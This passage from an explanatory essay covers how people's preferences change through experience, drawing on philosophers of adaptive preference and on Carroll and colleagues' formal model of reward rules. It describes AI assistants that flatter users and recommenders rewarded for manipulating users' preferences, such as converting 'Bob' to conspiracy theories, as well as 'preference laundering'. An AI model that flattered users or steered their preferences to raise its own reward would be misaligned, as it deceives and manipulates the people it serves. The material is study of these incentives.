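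A smaller comparison suggests that the gap may have closed. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, used the same 28 trained judges and 131 lay judges, and counted the majority verdict on each pair of passages. The gap on quality fell from 38.7 points to a statistically insignificant 6.7. But this analysis had only 90 verdicts from each group on the fine-tuned passages, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. The larger sample is better evidence that some of the gap remained.

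### What did training teach the readers?

Trained readers seem to have noticed particular faults. When the models worked from prompts, these readers were less likely to choose passages that detection software rated as probably AI-written. General readers penalised such passages much less, if at all. The software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés accounted for part of the trained readers' dislike, but were no longer a significant factor after fine-tuning.

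This is some evidence that training improved their perception. If they had favoured writing by people like themselves, they should have continued to prefer the human passages. They also explained their choices by citing details such as the narrator's perspective, imagery and sentence structure, while lay judges more often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow.

The trained readers had written the human passages themselves. They never judged their own work, but their courses may have taught them to admire each other's writing habits. They agreed with one another much more than the general readers did (0.41 versus 0.08 on the quality of prompted passages). This may be because they could all see the same qualities, or because they had all learned the same taste. They may also have taken more care because they received $75 for judging the quality of ten pairs, while general readers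 earned about $15 an hour.

Expertise matters more for some questions than for others. Chakrabarty and Dhillon mention a lay judge who complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. The complaint would be a mistake if the judge was assessing how well the passage imitated Wallace, but not if the judge was reporting what they enjoy reading. A developer building a tool to imitate novelists would therefore have good reason to rely on trained readers, while one building a tool to write stories for the general public would have less reason to overrule general readers.

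A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which of their preferred passages came from AI. Some began to question their own standards, and one worried about having looked mainly for readability rather than originality. Others came to value the process and intention behind a piece of writing more than its polish. Since the passages were the same, learning where they came from had changed what the writers said they valued.

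Unlike the colostomy patients and Stockholm drivers, none of these readers had lived with both options. The trained readers had studied literature for years but had not spent that long reading AI fiction. The study therefore shows how expertise affects judgment, but provides little evidence of what either group would prefer after reading both kinds of fiction for a long time.

### Asking people who tried it and went back

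In all three fields, experience came with something else that could affect people's judgment. Current patients had experience of a colostomy but also still had one. Stockholm's residents in 2011 had seen the charges work but had also got used to them. Trained readers knew more about writing but also belonged to the profession they were judging. A simple comparison between experienced and inexperienced judges can't separate the effect of experience from these other influences.

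People who have tried an option and then left it are more informative than current users, because they have experienced the option but no longer have it. If they agree with current users, the effect of experience has probably lasted. If they agree with people who never tried the option, either current users' preference depends on still having it or the former users have forgotten what it was like. The colostomy patients and Stockholm's voters gave opposite results, so neither outcome is safe to assume for AI assistants.

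The reason people left also matters. Colostomy patients needed a surgeon to reverse the operation, and Stockholm switched off the charges for everyone. People who stop using an AI assistant usually do so by choice, and many of them probably disliked it. Their opinions would make the assistant look worse than it seemed to most users.

A developer could avoid this problem by taking people who have used a new assistant for months and randomly assigning some to return to the old one for several weeks while the rest keep the new one. Both groups would then compare the two assistants. If everyone also kept a short diary while using each assistant, researchers could check whether those who went back had changed their minds or had only forgotten what the new one was like.

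## When should a changed preference count for less?

Suppose an experiment of this kind shows that months with a new assistant changed what people want. Two of them could still have reached the same preference in different ways. One woman used to want long answers and now wants short ones because she found that she could check them faster. Another also wanted long answers, but her assistant kept giving short ones however she asked, and after a few weeks she stopped minding. Both now choose short answers, but the first woman learned something and the second gave up. It seems natural to trust the first woman's preference more, but philosophers disagree about why, and about how to tell such people apart.

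### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which popularised the idea of an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting to what is available. Elster was criticising the utilitarian habit of judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, keeping the grapes out of reach does the fox no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't reach them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them out of reach.

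The fox doesn't notice himself adapting. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and from learning. One sign of learning is that the change doesn't reverse. Suppose someone who prefers the city moves to the country and comes to like it better. If she moves back and soon prefers the city again, she had probably just got used to the country. If she still prefers the country, she may have learned something about it. By this standard, the former colostomy patients seem to have adapted, although forgetting would produce the same result.

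Elster also pointed out that necessity can't explain a want if the person is free to act otherwise and knows it. A fox who turns down grapes within easy reach does dislike them. Such freedom rules out resignation but not other kinds of influence, since someone with many options may still have picked up her tastes from advertising.

### Contentment in bad conditions

The economist Amartya Sen worried that people who have been deprived for a long time stop complaining, which makes their deprivation look mild. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did, even though widows were especially deprived. Sen proposed judging people's lives by what they are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities, rather than by how satisfied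 they say they are.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the argument in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Jayamma, a woman who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less pay than the men and had no prospect of promotion to the better jobs open to them. Jayamma didn't protest, because she regarded this as the way things were. Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities, including health and bodily integrity, that a society should secure for people whether or not they demand them. An AI developer would do something similar by keeping a standard such as accuracy fixed regardless of what raters clicked on.

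Raters of AI answers are rarely in anything like Jayamma's position, but they can adapt in a similar way. Someone who has only ever used an assistant that sounds certain about everything may never think to complain about that. Adaptation is therefore a problem for status-quo raters too, because their satisfaction with the present assistant may show only that they have stopped expecting anything better.

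### When adapting is reasonable

Everyone adjusts their aims to what they can get. A footballer who accepts at 30 that he won't turn professional, and comes to love coaching, hasn't obviously made a mistake. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that people generally have good reason to act on a preference they would endorse on reflection, even if they acquired it by adapting.

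The debate about patients' valuations includes similar cases. Helgesson and colleagues quote a paper in which learning new skills and changing one's activities count as "laudable adaptation". They also cite the example of a woman with multiple sclerosis who finds that minor daily frustrations no longer bother her much. She may have gained a sense of proportion that healthy people lack.

Discounting adaptive preferences can also silence people. Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), considers disabled people who say they value being disabled. Others often dismiss this as adaptation, but that assumes disability makes a life worse, which is the claim in dispute. People could use the same reasoning to dismiss a gay man in a hostile society who says he is glad to be gay.

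This objection also applies to AI. Suppose people who talk to a chatbot companion every day say they are better off for it. If a developer has already decided that such companionship is harmful, and treats their satisfaction as a symptom of the harm, nothing they say could change the developer's mind.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader denies that people with adaptive preferences have lost the ability to think for themselves. A woman who eats less so that her husband and sons can eat more may be making a sensible bargain, given how much she depends on them. Khader is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up in better ones. Even then, Khader wants outsiders to consult the people who hold these preferences and decide with them what to do, instead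 of overruling them. A developer who took this advice would ask a rater with a suspicious preference more questions and offer her better alternatives before giving her labels less weight.

### Judging how a change happened

A government can be legitimate because of how it came to power, even if its policies are poor. Ammann (2023), in *The Value Change Problem*, applies this idea to people's values. It is hard to call a change of values good or bad, because the change also alters the standard the person would judge it by. We can still ask whether the change came about in an acceptable way.

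Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until the music moves him. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video site starts recommending clips, and is obsessed within weeks.

In Ammann's view, the cases differ in how far each person directed the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley's case is mixed. Finley could have closed the site, but its algorithm served the company's income more than Finley's musical education, and such sites can encourage compulsive use.

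Ammann mainly argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* makes the same argument. The requirement not to prevent legitimate change matters because the easiest way to avoid manipulating someone is to keep serving the preferences they started with. A music service that relied only on Daniel's early ratings would never have played him any jazz.

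Self-direction doesn't settle every case, as Ammann acknowledges. Antidepressants can change what someone cares about by acting on the brain, without giving them any new reasons, yet most people see nothing wrong with this if the patient chose the treatment knowingly. Some changes, such as those that come with becoming a parent, are acceptable even though nobody can stop halfway.

### Four tests of a taste for flattery

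Philosophers have proposed several ways to judge whether a preference is really a person's own. This section applies four of them to an invented user, a man who writes short stories and shows his drafts to an assistant. In January he wants frank criticism, but the assistant praises nearly everything. By June he prefers this assistant to a franker one. Users can still end up with an assistant that agrees too readily, although flattery is less common than it was when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (2026), OpenAI has retired that model and said that its successor, GPT-5, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds.

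One test is whether the writer would accept how his preference developed. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't have resisted its development had she been paying attention to it. In January the writer would probably have resisted, since he had asked for criticism. In June he might accept the change, saying that he would have stopped writing without the encouragement. The answer depends on when we ask him, and the flattery may have produced his June answer.

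Another test is whether the writer would keep his preference if he knew what had caused it. Bernard Williams proposed a similar test for beliefs that serve the interests of the powerful, asking whether people would give them up if they understood how they came to hold them. We could show the writer that the assistant praises a deliberately bad story just as warmly. He might lose interest in its opinion, or he might reply that he never took the praise seriously and enjoys it anyway.

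This test requires specific information. People may keep a preference after a general warning, like the banners in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, because the warning was easy to ignore.

One test, suggested by Elster's point about freedom, is whether the writer had alternatives. He knew he could switch to a franker assistant on any day, so his preference passes. But being able to switch is of little use to someone who no longer wants to. A stricter test would be whether he has used a frank assistant recently enough to judge it fairly.

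The remaining test is whether whoever influenced the writer profited from the change. Williams argued that people's acceptance of a power doesn't justify it if that power produced the acceptance. A company that creates a taste for its own product deserves similar suspicion. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI denies that it aims to hold people's attention, but it also says that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it expects people who find ChatGPT helpful to subscribe for the long term. The writer's new taste would therefore fail the test.

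Discounting any preference the company profits from would also discount a writer's taste for honest criticism, if the criticism improved his stories and he kept paying for it. A fairer test is whether the company would have encouraged the same taste if it made no money from it. Outsiders can rarely tell, although OpenAI did withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update that users had liked.

If the writer knows that the praise is empty and still wants it, the tests give conflicting results. He keeps the preference even though he knows its cause, and he was free to leave. But the company profited, and he would have objected in January. Combining the four results into one score would hide where they conflict.

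Knowledge of the cause seems the most useful of these tests for a developer, because a developer can run it. The developer could show the writer the praise for the bad story and then repeat the comparison. If he now picks the franker assistant, his earlier labels should count for less. If he still picks the flattering one, his choice is decent evidence that he enjoys being encouraged, but not that his stories are good, and a reward model shouldn't learn from it that praise is accurate.

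### Perhaps his values never changed

Some people think that most apparent changes of value are really changes in people's estimates of their values. On this view, we don't know directly what we value, so we estimate it from experience and revise the estimate when we get more evidence. John Wentworth and David Lorell defended a view of this kind in a 2024 online essay. In 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed a different way to explain apparent changes in taste while treating tastes as fixed. They suggested that someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at enjoying it, while the underlying taste for that enjoyment stays the same.

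Either account fits Daniel well. He may always have been someone who would love jazz once he could follow it. The first account also simply explains what went wrong for the writer, if he took the praise at face value. He wanted to write good stories all along, and the assistant gave him bad evidence about whether he was doing so. His labels should count for less because they rest on a mistake, and we don't have to decide whether his new values are legitimate.

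The view makes a testable prediction. Someone with sensible estimates can't expect them to move in a particular direction. Suppose the writer thinks a frank assistant is equally likely to be worth 80 points or 20 to him, so his estimate is 50. A long trial will move his estimate to 80 or 20, but their average is still 50. If he could predict that six months of use would raise his estimate to 70, he should raise it to 70 today.

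When most people who try something change their preferences in the same direction, either they shared a mistake at the start or something other than learning contributed to the change. A shared mistake is plausible in Shi and colleagues' experiments, where people expected strangers to be more judgmental than the strangers actually were. Researchers could look for such mistakes by asking people beforehand how they expect an option to turn out. If their forecasts are accurate and their preferences shift anyway, better information is an unlikely explanation.

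Some cases don't fit the view. The woman in Bykvist's marriage example will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she doesn't, and those two preferences can't both be accurate estimates of one fixed ranking. Having children may also do more than reveal what someone always valued, since many parents come to care about a particular person who didn't exist before. But the view is probably often right about choices between styles of answer, where it gives a reason to prefer recent labels unless something has distorted the rater's evidence.

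### Earlier and later selves

If someone's values really have changed, we need to know whether the old ones still matter. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes desires that depend on their own continuation from desires that don't. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want to only if I still feel like it by then. But Parfit describes wanting, when young, to be a poet, whether or not he went on wanting it. Even so, once the desire has gone, it is hard to believe that he has a reason to write poems now.

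Another of his examples gives the earlier self more authority. A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit large estates, and his socialist ideals make him want to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears losing these ideals as he ages, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, she may feel she owes her loyalty to the young man she made the promise to.

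Most preferences about an assistant's answers are like the wish for a moonlight swim, in that they apply only while the person still has them. Someone who likes short answers in January doesn't usually want them in June if her tastes have changed, so her January labels can lapse. But a writer who says "don't let me fool myself about my work" is asking for something closer to what the nobleman wanted, a request that holds even if the person later changes their mind.

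In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people making a decision should take a weighted average of how much their past, present and future selves value each option. The invented scores below, out of ten, show how that might work for the writer.

| | Frank assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| January self | 9 | 3 |
| June self | 5 | 8 |
| Next year's self (forecast) | 6 | 7 |
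| Average with equal weights | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Average with weights of 20%, 50% and 30% | 6.1 | 6.7 |

Weighting the selves equally favours the frank assistant, while giving the present self more weight favours the flattering one. Pettigrew's method makes the choice of weights explicit but doesn't produce a set that everyone must accept. It also requires all the selves' scores to be on the same scale, which comparisons alone can't guarantee. The forecast for next year depends on which assistant the writer uses until then, so the flattering assistant could raise its own average by changing the person who will score it. Formal work on training objectives has to deal with this problem.

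Agnes Callard pays more attention to the person's own part in the change. In *Aspiration* (2018), she asks how anyone can rationally try to acquire a value they don't yet have. Someone might take a music appreciation class because she senses something worth loving in symphonies that still bore her. She can't fully explain her reason until she has learned to love the music. Callard calls such reasons proleptic because they anticipate a value the person only partly grasps. The student trusts her future taste over her present one, which she is trying to improve.

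In January, the writer may have been an aspirant who disliked reading criticism but asked for it because he hoped to become someone who could use it. If so, a thumbs-down on a harsh comment would have shown that the comment stung, as he expected, and would have been poor evidence of what he wanted. His later taste for praise would count for less because it took him away from what he was trying to become. But an aspiration can also come from pressure. Elsa might have joined the cult because its members persuaded her she ought to love jazz.

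### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, defines acceptable reliance on Claude as reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and can rely on Claude without any problem. This changes if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in her interest. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

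Anthropic wants people to come back to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it improves their lives and not out of compulsion. Claude's constitution describes flattery as corrosive, but it also describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to fix it the user's way.

The standard is close to Bruckner's and has the same practical difficulty. Claude usually can't watch the person reflect, so it has to predict what they would endorse. It would predict that the writer would endorse criticism if it went by his January request, but praise if it went by his behaviour in June.

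OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced a new version on 29 October, organised around five values, including human agency, meaning people's ability to make their own choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rejects both aiming for immediate approval and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT, as the document now calls the model, should consider how a user might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had more time to think. It can raise these points before someone sends an angry email, for example, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the AI should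 warn people about their mistakes but still let them go ahead.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new Model Spec treats users' feedback as evidence of the style they prefer. The spec is stricter about objectivity. Users can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. The writer's fondness for praise would therefore not justify a biased verdict on his stories, although he could presumably ask for a one-sided list of their strengths. OpenAI says its current models don't fully meet these aims, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026).

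One of the Model Spec's examples resembles Parfit's nobleman on a smaller scale. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) describes the example, in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse and later asks it to order a chocolate fondant. ChatGPT should ask him once whether he wants to make an exception, and place the order if he says yes. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask, because his earlier request was about impulses. The nobleman wanted his wife to refuse him, whereas OpenAI wants ChatGPT only to remind the user of his earlier request. Similarly, when a rater's label in June conflicts with a standard she set in January, a developer could show her the old standard and ask whether she is making an exception or has changed her mind.

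## Which version of a person should a system be trained to satisfy?

A developer can ask one rater whether she has changed her mind, but must choose in advance a general rule for which scores count in training. The rule could use the rater's preferences at the start, at each moment or at the end. The choice is harder when the system can affect who she becomes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight such rules in a mathematical model. It finds that each one either rewards systems for changing people in questionable ways or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing.

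### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities T(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is called the horizon.

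An ordinary MDP has one unchanging reward function. That suits a game with fixed scoring better than it suits people, whose preferences drift with experience, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), which adds a set Θ of versions of the person. Each version θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The transition probabilities become T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the world, the person or both.

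Each version can also score steps that happen while the person is in a different state. A sober woman may have firm views about what her friends should let her do when she is drunk, and her drunk self may disagree. The value of a policy therefore depends on which version judges it:

EU_θ(π) = the expected sum of R_θ(s, a, s′) over all H steps under policy π

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy maximises EU_θ for every version θ that the person could become. Someone then has to decide which versions the system should be trained to satisfy.

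To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare a policy with inaction, written π_noop, under which the system does nothing. People change anyway, so inaction produces its own probability distribution over the sequence of versions θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

A training objective has an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. The definition covers good influence, such as a tutor's, and unintended influence, as when the only way to score well changes the person as a side effect.

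The definition of a version includes beliefs and moods as well as values, because existing methods for learning a reward function can't reliably separate them. For instance, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses training and interface design to change how raters state their preferences without changing their underlying reward function. A method that uses only their labels could wrongly treat this as a change in what they wanted.

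### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob never wants to be shown conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but once he is one, he always wants to be shown them, even if he stops being one.

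| Action | Natural Bob's score | Influenced Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

An obvious rule is to add up Bob's scores as he gives them, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Developers do something similar when they train recommendation systems to maximise clicks over a long period. Natural Bob scores the first conspiracy video at −100, but by the next step he is a conspiracy theorist and scores the second at +100. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time gives a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), and leaving him alone gives 10H.

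| Steps | Total if left alone | Total if always shown conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step on, the system gets more reward by converting Bob. Natural Bob would still score three steps of conspiracy theories at −300, but the rule doesn't use his preferences after the first step.

If −100 seems too small for how much natural Bob minds what he would become, he could report −10,000 instead, which would protect him over short horizons. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to make conversion worthwhile again, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

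Real-time reward can even favor an action that a person likes less than the alternative both before and after she changes. In another of their examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before she changes, and at 25 and 20 afterwards. Both versions prefer inaction by five points, but the changed version scores everything 20 points higher, so the system earns most by influencing her at every step except the last. This looks like scale recalibration. A rater who has become more generous with her scores may be no better off, yet a system trained on them would be rewarded for making her more generous. Forced choices would again offer some protection.

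### Why a longer horizon can make influence pay

Bob's case is an example of a more general pattern that Carroll and colleagues proved for a simple class of DR-MDPs. In these, the person has two versions, the number of states is finite, and nothing happens by chance. The first version becomes the second only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and the change cannot be reversed.

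After the change, some policy may earn a higher average real-time score per step than any policy that never changes the person. If so, the theorem implies that every policy that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will change her, because the change lowers the score once but the gain recurs at every later step. If the change loses 100 points and then adds one point per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 100 steps.

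The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because doing nothing returns him to his natural state, but the same arithmetic applies to him. Whether an AI assistant meets the condition is an empirical question. Many people in Kirk and colleagues' trial tired of the warm AI, so not every change in a user leads to higher scores.

Training a system over only one or two steps would keep it from influencing Bob, but would not prevent harmful influence that works immediately. A system trained to look one step ahead will favor clickbait, because readers click right away and only later come to distrust the site. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon, however, might reward a system for forming addictive habits in its users, since the gains from those habits come later.

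It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks one item at a time, always the one with the best predicted long-term result. They show that if its developer keeps retraining it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system trained to plan far ahead. A developer who trains an assistant on satisfaction six months later could therefore give it an incentive to influence users over the long term, even while training it one answer at a time.

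### Serving the person who was there at the start

Initial reward has the starting version of the person, θ₀, score every step. This is meant to remove the system's reason to change someone, since the changed person's scores don't count. It protects Bob as long as he starts in his natural state.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the same rule trains the system to keep him one. Even if he stopped believing the theories by chance, the best policy under that rule would be to convert him again. This is reward lock-in, in which training on preferences fixed at one moment makes a system resist or ignore later changes. Collecting new preferences may not help, because a person the system has kept from changing will ask for the same thing again.

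Lock-in can involve ordinary tastes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person and a robot cooking together in the game Overcooked. Each finished dish is worth 25 points and requires three onions and one plate. The person also enjoys some tasks for their own sake, and doing a task makes her enjoy it more. At first she enjoys only delivering plates. If she delivered an onion, she would begin to enjoy delivering onions, but her original self would gain nothing from the onions she then chose to deliver. A robot trained on initial reward would therefore have a reason to block her from delivering one.

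Real-time reward has the opposite fault in this game. Someone who loves plates gets one point of enjoyment per dish, and someone who loves onions gets three. So the robot could earn more by blocking a plate lover from the plates until she gave in and learned to like onions.

Maximizing initial reward can also change a person's preferences from the ones it is meant to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's case of a would-be poet, whom they call Derek. His greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it won't make him happy, but he never starts. An AI assistant could motivate him, but once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each further step at −10. Maximizing initial reward still means pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, because the younger Derek scores those years highly. This would be true however low the older Derek's scores were.

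Real-time reward would leave Derek alone, so it gives the better answer for him and the worse one for Bob. Derek's case is less clear than Bob's, though, because he wanted to be a poet whether or not he enjoyed it, and someone who respects that kind of ambition might think a little encouragement was right. It is harder to defend an assistant that keeps encouraging him for decades after he has lost the ambition.

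### Serving the person who is there at the end

Final reward scores every step by the preferences of the person's last version, θ_H. People often understand a choice better after living with it, which is the usual argument for trusting experience. If clickbait has disillusioned a reader, her later self will rate it poorly, so a system trained on final reward will avoid it.

But under final reward, the system can choose which version of Bob does the scoring. It would convert Bob even if it had only one step, because converted Bob scores that step at 100 while natural Bob scores inaction at 10. Final reward ignores Bob's first objection, which real-time reward at least counts.

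Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF resembles final reward on a small scale. A rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced her. Training can therefore favour answers that win her over through flattery, an air of authority or the omission of awkward facts.

### The eight rules compared

In the table, r(t; θ) is the score that version θ gives step t. Each sum runs over all steps, and training maximises its expected value. The last two columns give the best policy under each rule, assuming Bob starts in his natural state.

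| Rule | What training maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(t; θₜ) | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | Σ r(t; θ_H) | Convert him | Push him into poetry |
| Initial reward | Σ r(t; θ₀) | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Σ r(t; θ), averaged over who he would be at step t under inaction | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
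| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(t; θₜ), using only policies that don't influence him | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | r(t; θₜ) for the current step only | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(t; θ_P), where θ_P is one chosen version | Depends on θ_P | Depends on θ_P |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: every version must accept the policy | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

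The natural-shifts rule is meant to avoid lock-in by training the system to satisfy the versions of a person that would have existed without it. If someone would have matured anyway, the assistant adapts as she changes. But the rule gives the system no credit for helping her become someone she wouldn't have become alone, and it still fails Derek, who would have stayed ambitious without the system.

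Constrained real-time reward maximises the scores a person gives at each moment, but doesn't allow the system to influence her preferences. This removes the incentive to change her, but it would also stop a therapy chatbot from helping a patient change. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it allows is inaction.

A myopic reward ignores future results, so the system gets no benefit from changing a person's preferences for later. This fails when the influence increases the reward immediately, as with clickbait.

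The privileged reward approach treats one version of the person as the right judge, perhaps a fully informed one like Railton's A+. The outcome then depends on which version is chosen, and that choice has to come from outside the model. Even a sensible choice can have odd results. For example, privileging the ambitious Derek's preferences would turn him into the unhappy Derek.

### A veto for every version

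ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and it starts from a condition they call unambiguous desirability. A policy meets this condition if every version of the person that the system could bring about thinks it at least as good as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Inaction always passes. To avoid choosing it unnecessarily, the rule also requires Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for the rest.

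The rule does allow some influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career he or she took up, but already thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome and would still think so in either career. An assistant may therefore encourage either one. Pettigrew has suggested a similar test for nudges (small changes in how someone presents a choice), based on whether people would approve of the nudge both before and after it.

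ParetoUD also has a technical advantage. Each version of Bob compares two policies on its own scale, so nobody has to decide whether ten points from natural Bob equal ten from influenced Bob.

The drawback is that a single dissenting version can block everything. Each time the system shows a conspiracy theory, natural Bob loses 110 points compared with inaction, so only inaction passes. The veto also extends to versions that may never exist. If a tutoring system could make a pupil hate being taught, that hypothetical version of her could veto the tutoring, even if the system had no plan to create it. The more ways a system could change someone, the harder it is for any policy to pass.

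The rule also gives special status to whatever counts as doing nothing, which builds in something like status quo bias. In Stockholm, a driver's 2005 preferences could have blocked the congestion charge that the same driver supported in 2007. The baseline can also be unclear. Researchers who study social media have compared ranking algorithms with a chronological feed, with random posts and with no platform at all. For a new assistant, "inaction" could mean having the old assistant or having none, and the rule could give different results depending on which is used.

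### Are raters like earlier and later selves?

Status-quo raters resemble the starting version of a person because they judge the alternative before the change, while experienced raters resemble the final version. On this reading, a developer who uses only status-quo raters risks lock-in, and one who uses only experienced raters rewards the assistant for changing people so that they approve of it.

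Suppose that a month with style B turns a status-quo rater from the earlier invented panel into an experienced one. Style A's fitted score is 0.85 points above style B's for status-quo raters and 1.39 points below it for experienced ones. Initial reward favours staying with A, and so does ParetoUD if A is the baseline, because the earlier self would veto the switch.

Real-time reward doesn't determine whether staying or switching is better, because comparisons measure only differences in reward, and we have to choose a zero point for each version of the person. If A is worth 0 to both versions, staying yields 0, while switching yields -0.85 in the first month and 1.39 in every later month, so switching has the higher total from the second month. If B is worth 0 to both versions, staying yields 0.85 a month and switching yields 0, so staying always has the higher total. Both choices of zero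 fit the labels equally well. Final reward has the same problem, because it compares the approval of two different final selves. A developer who wants to trade off earlier and later selves therefore needs information beyond the choices those selves make.

Raters also differ from selves because the model follows one person over time, while a pool of raters contains different people. An experienced rater may have kept using style B because she liked it from the start, in which case her preferences are little evidence of what a status-quo rater would come to prefer. A person's later self replaces the earlier one in the model, but status-quo raters remain in the pool, and some of them will never switch.

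Another difference is that a status-quo rater who rejects style B may have misjudged it from a brief sample, whereas Natural Bob's objection to conspiracy theories isn't a mistake about what they are like. If she later discovers her mistake, that would count as a change of version under the model, so using the model could protect a misunderstanding as firmly as a considered objection.

What counts as "initial" or "final" also depends on how long a step lasts. Someone who has just finished reading an answer gives final feedback if each word is a step, but has barely started if each step is a month of use. Carroll and colleagues therefore match ordinary RLHF to final reward when they treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a step, and to myopic reward when they treat each reply as a step.

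Carroll and colleagues describe conditions under which data from many people could stand in for data from one person. The information available to the system must identify which version of a person is giving each score, which anonymous comparisons don't do. People in the same version must also change in the same way, and the data must cover enough different people and situations. If these conditions aren't met, Carroll and colleagues expect the pooled reward model to act like a privileged reward, except that the privileged version is a mixture that may match nobody.

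A separate reward model for each user would avoid mixing different people's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this approach but warns that it makes manipulation easier, because a system that knows a person's weaknesses can tailor its persuasion to them. The system could gradually shift the person's preferences towards ones that suit its own objectives and then appear to be serving their wishes, which the paper calls preference laundering. Personalisation would thus make the data fit the DR-MDP better, but it would also make it more pressing to address the DR-MDP's central problem, that a system can influence the preferences it is trained to satisfy.

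### Same numbers, different verdicts

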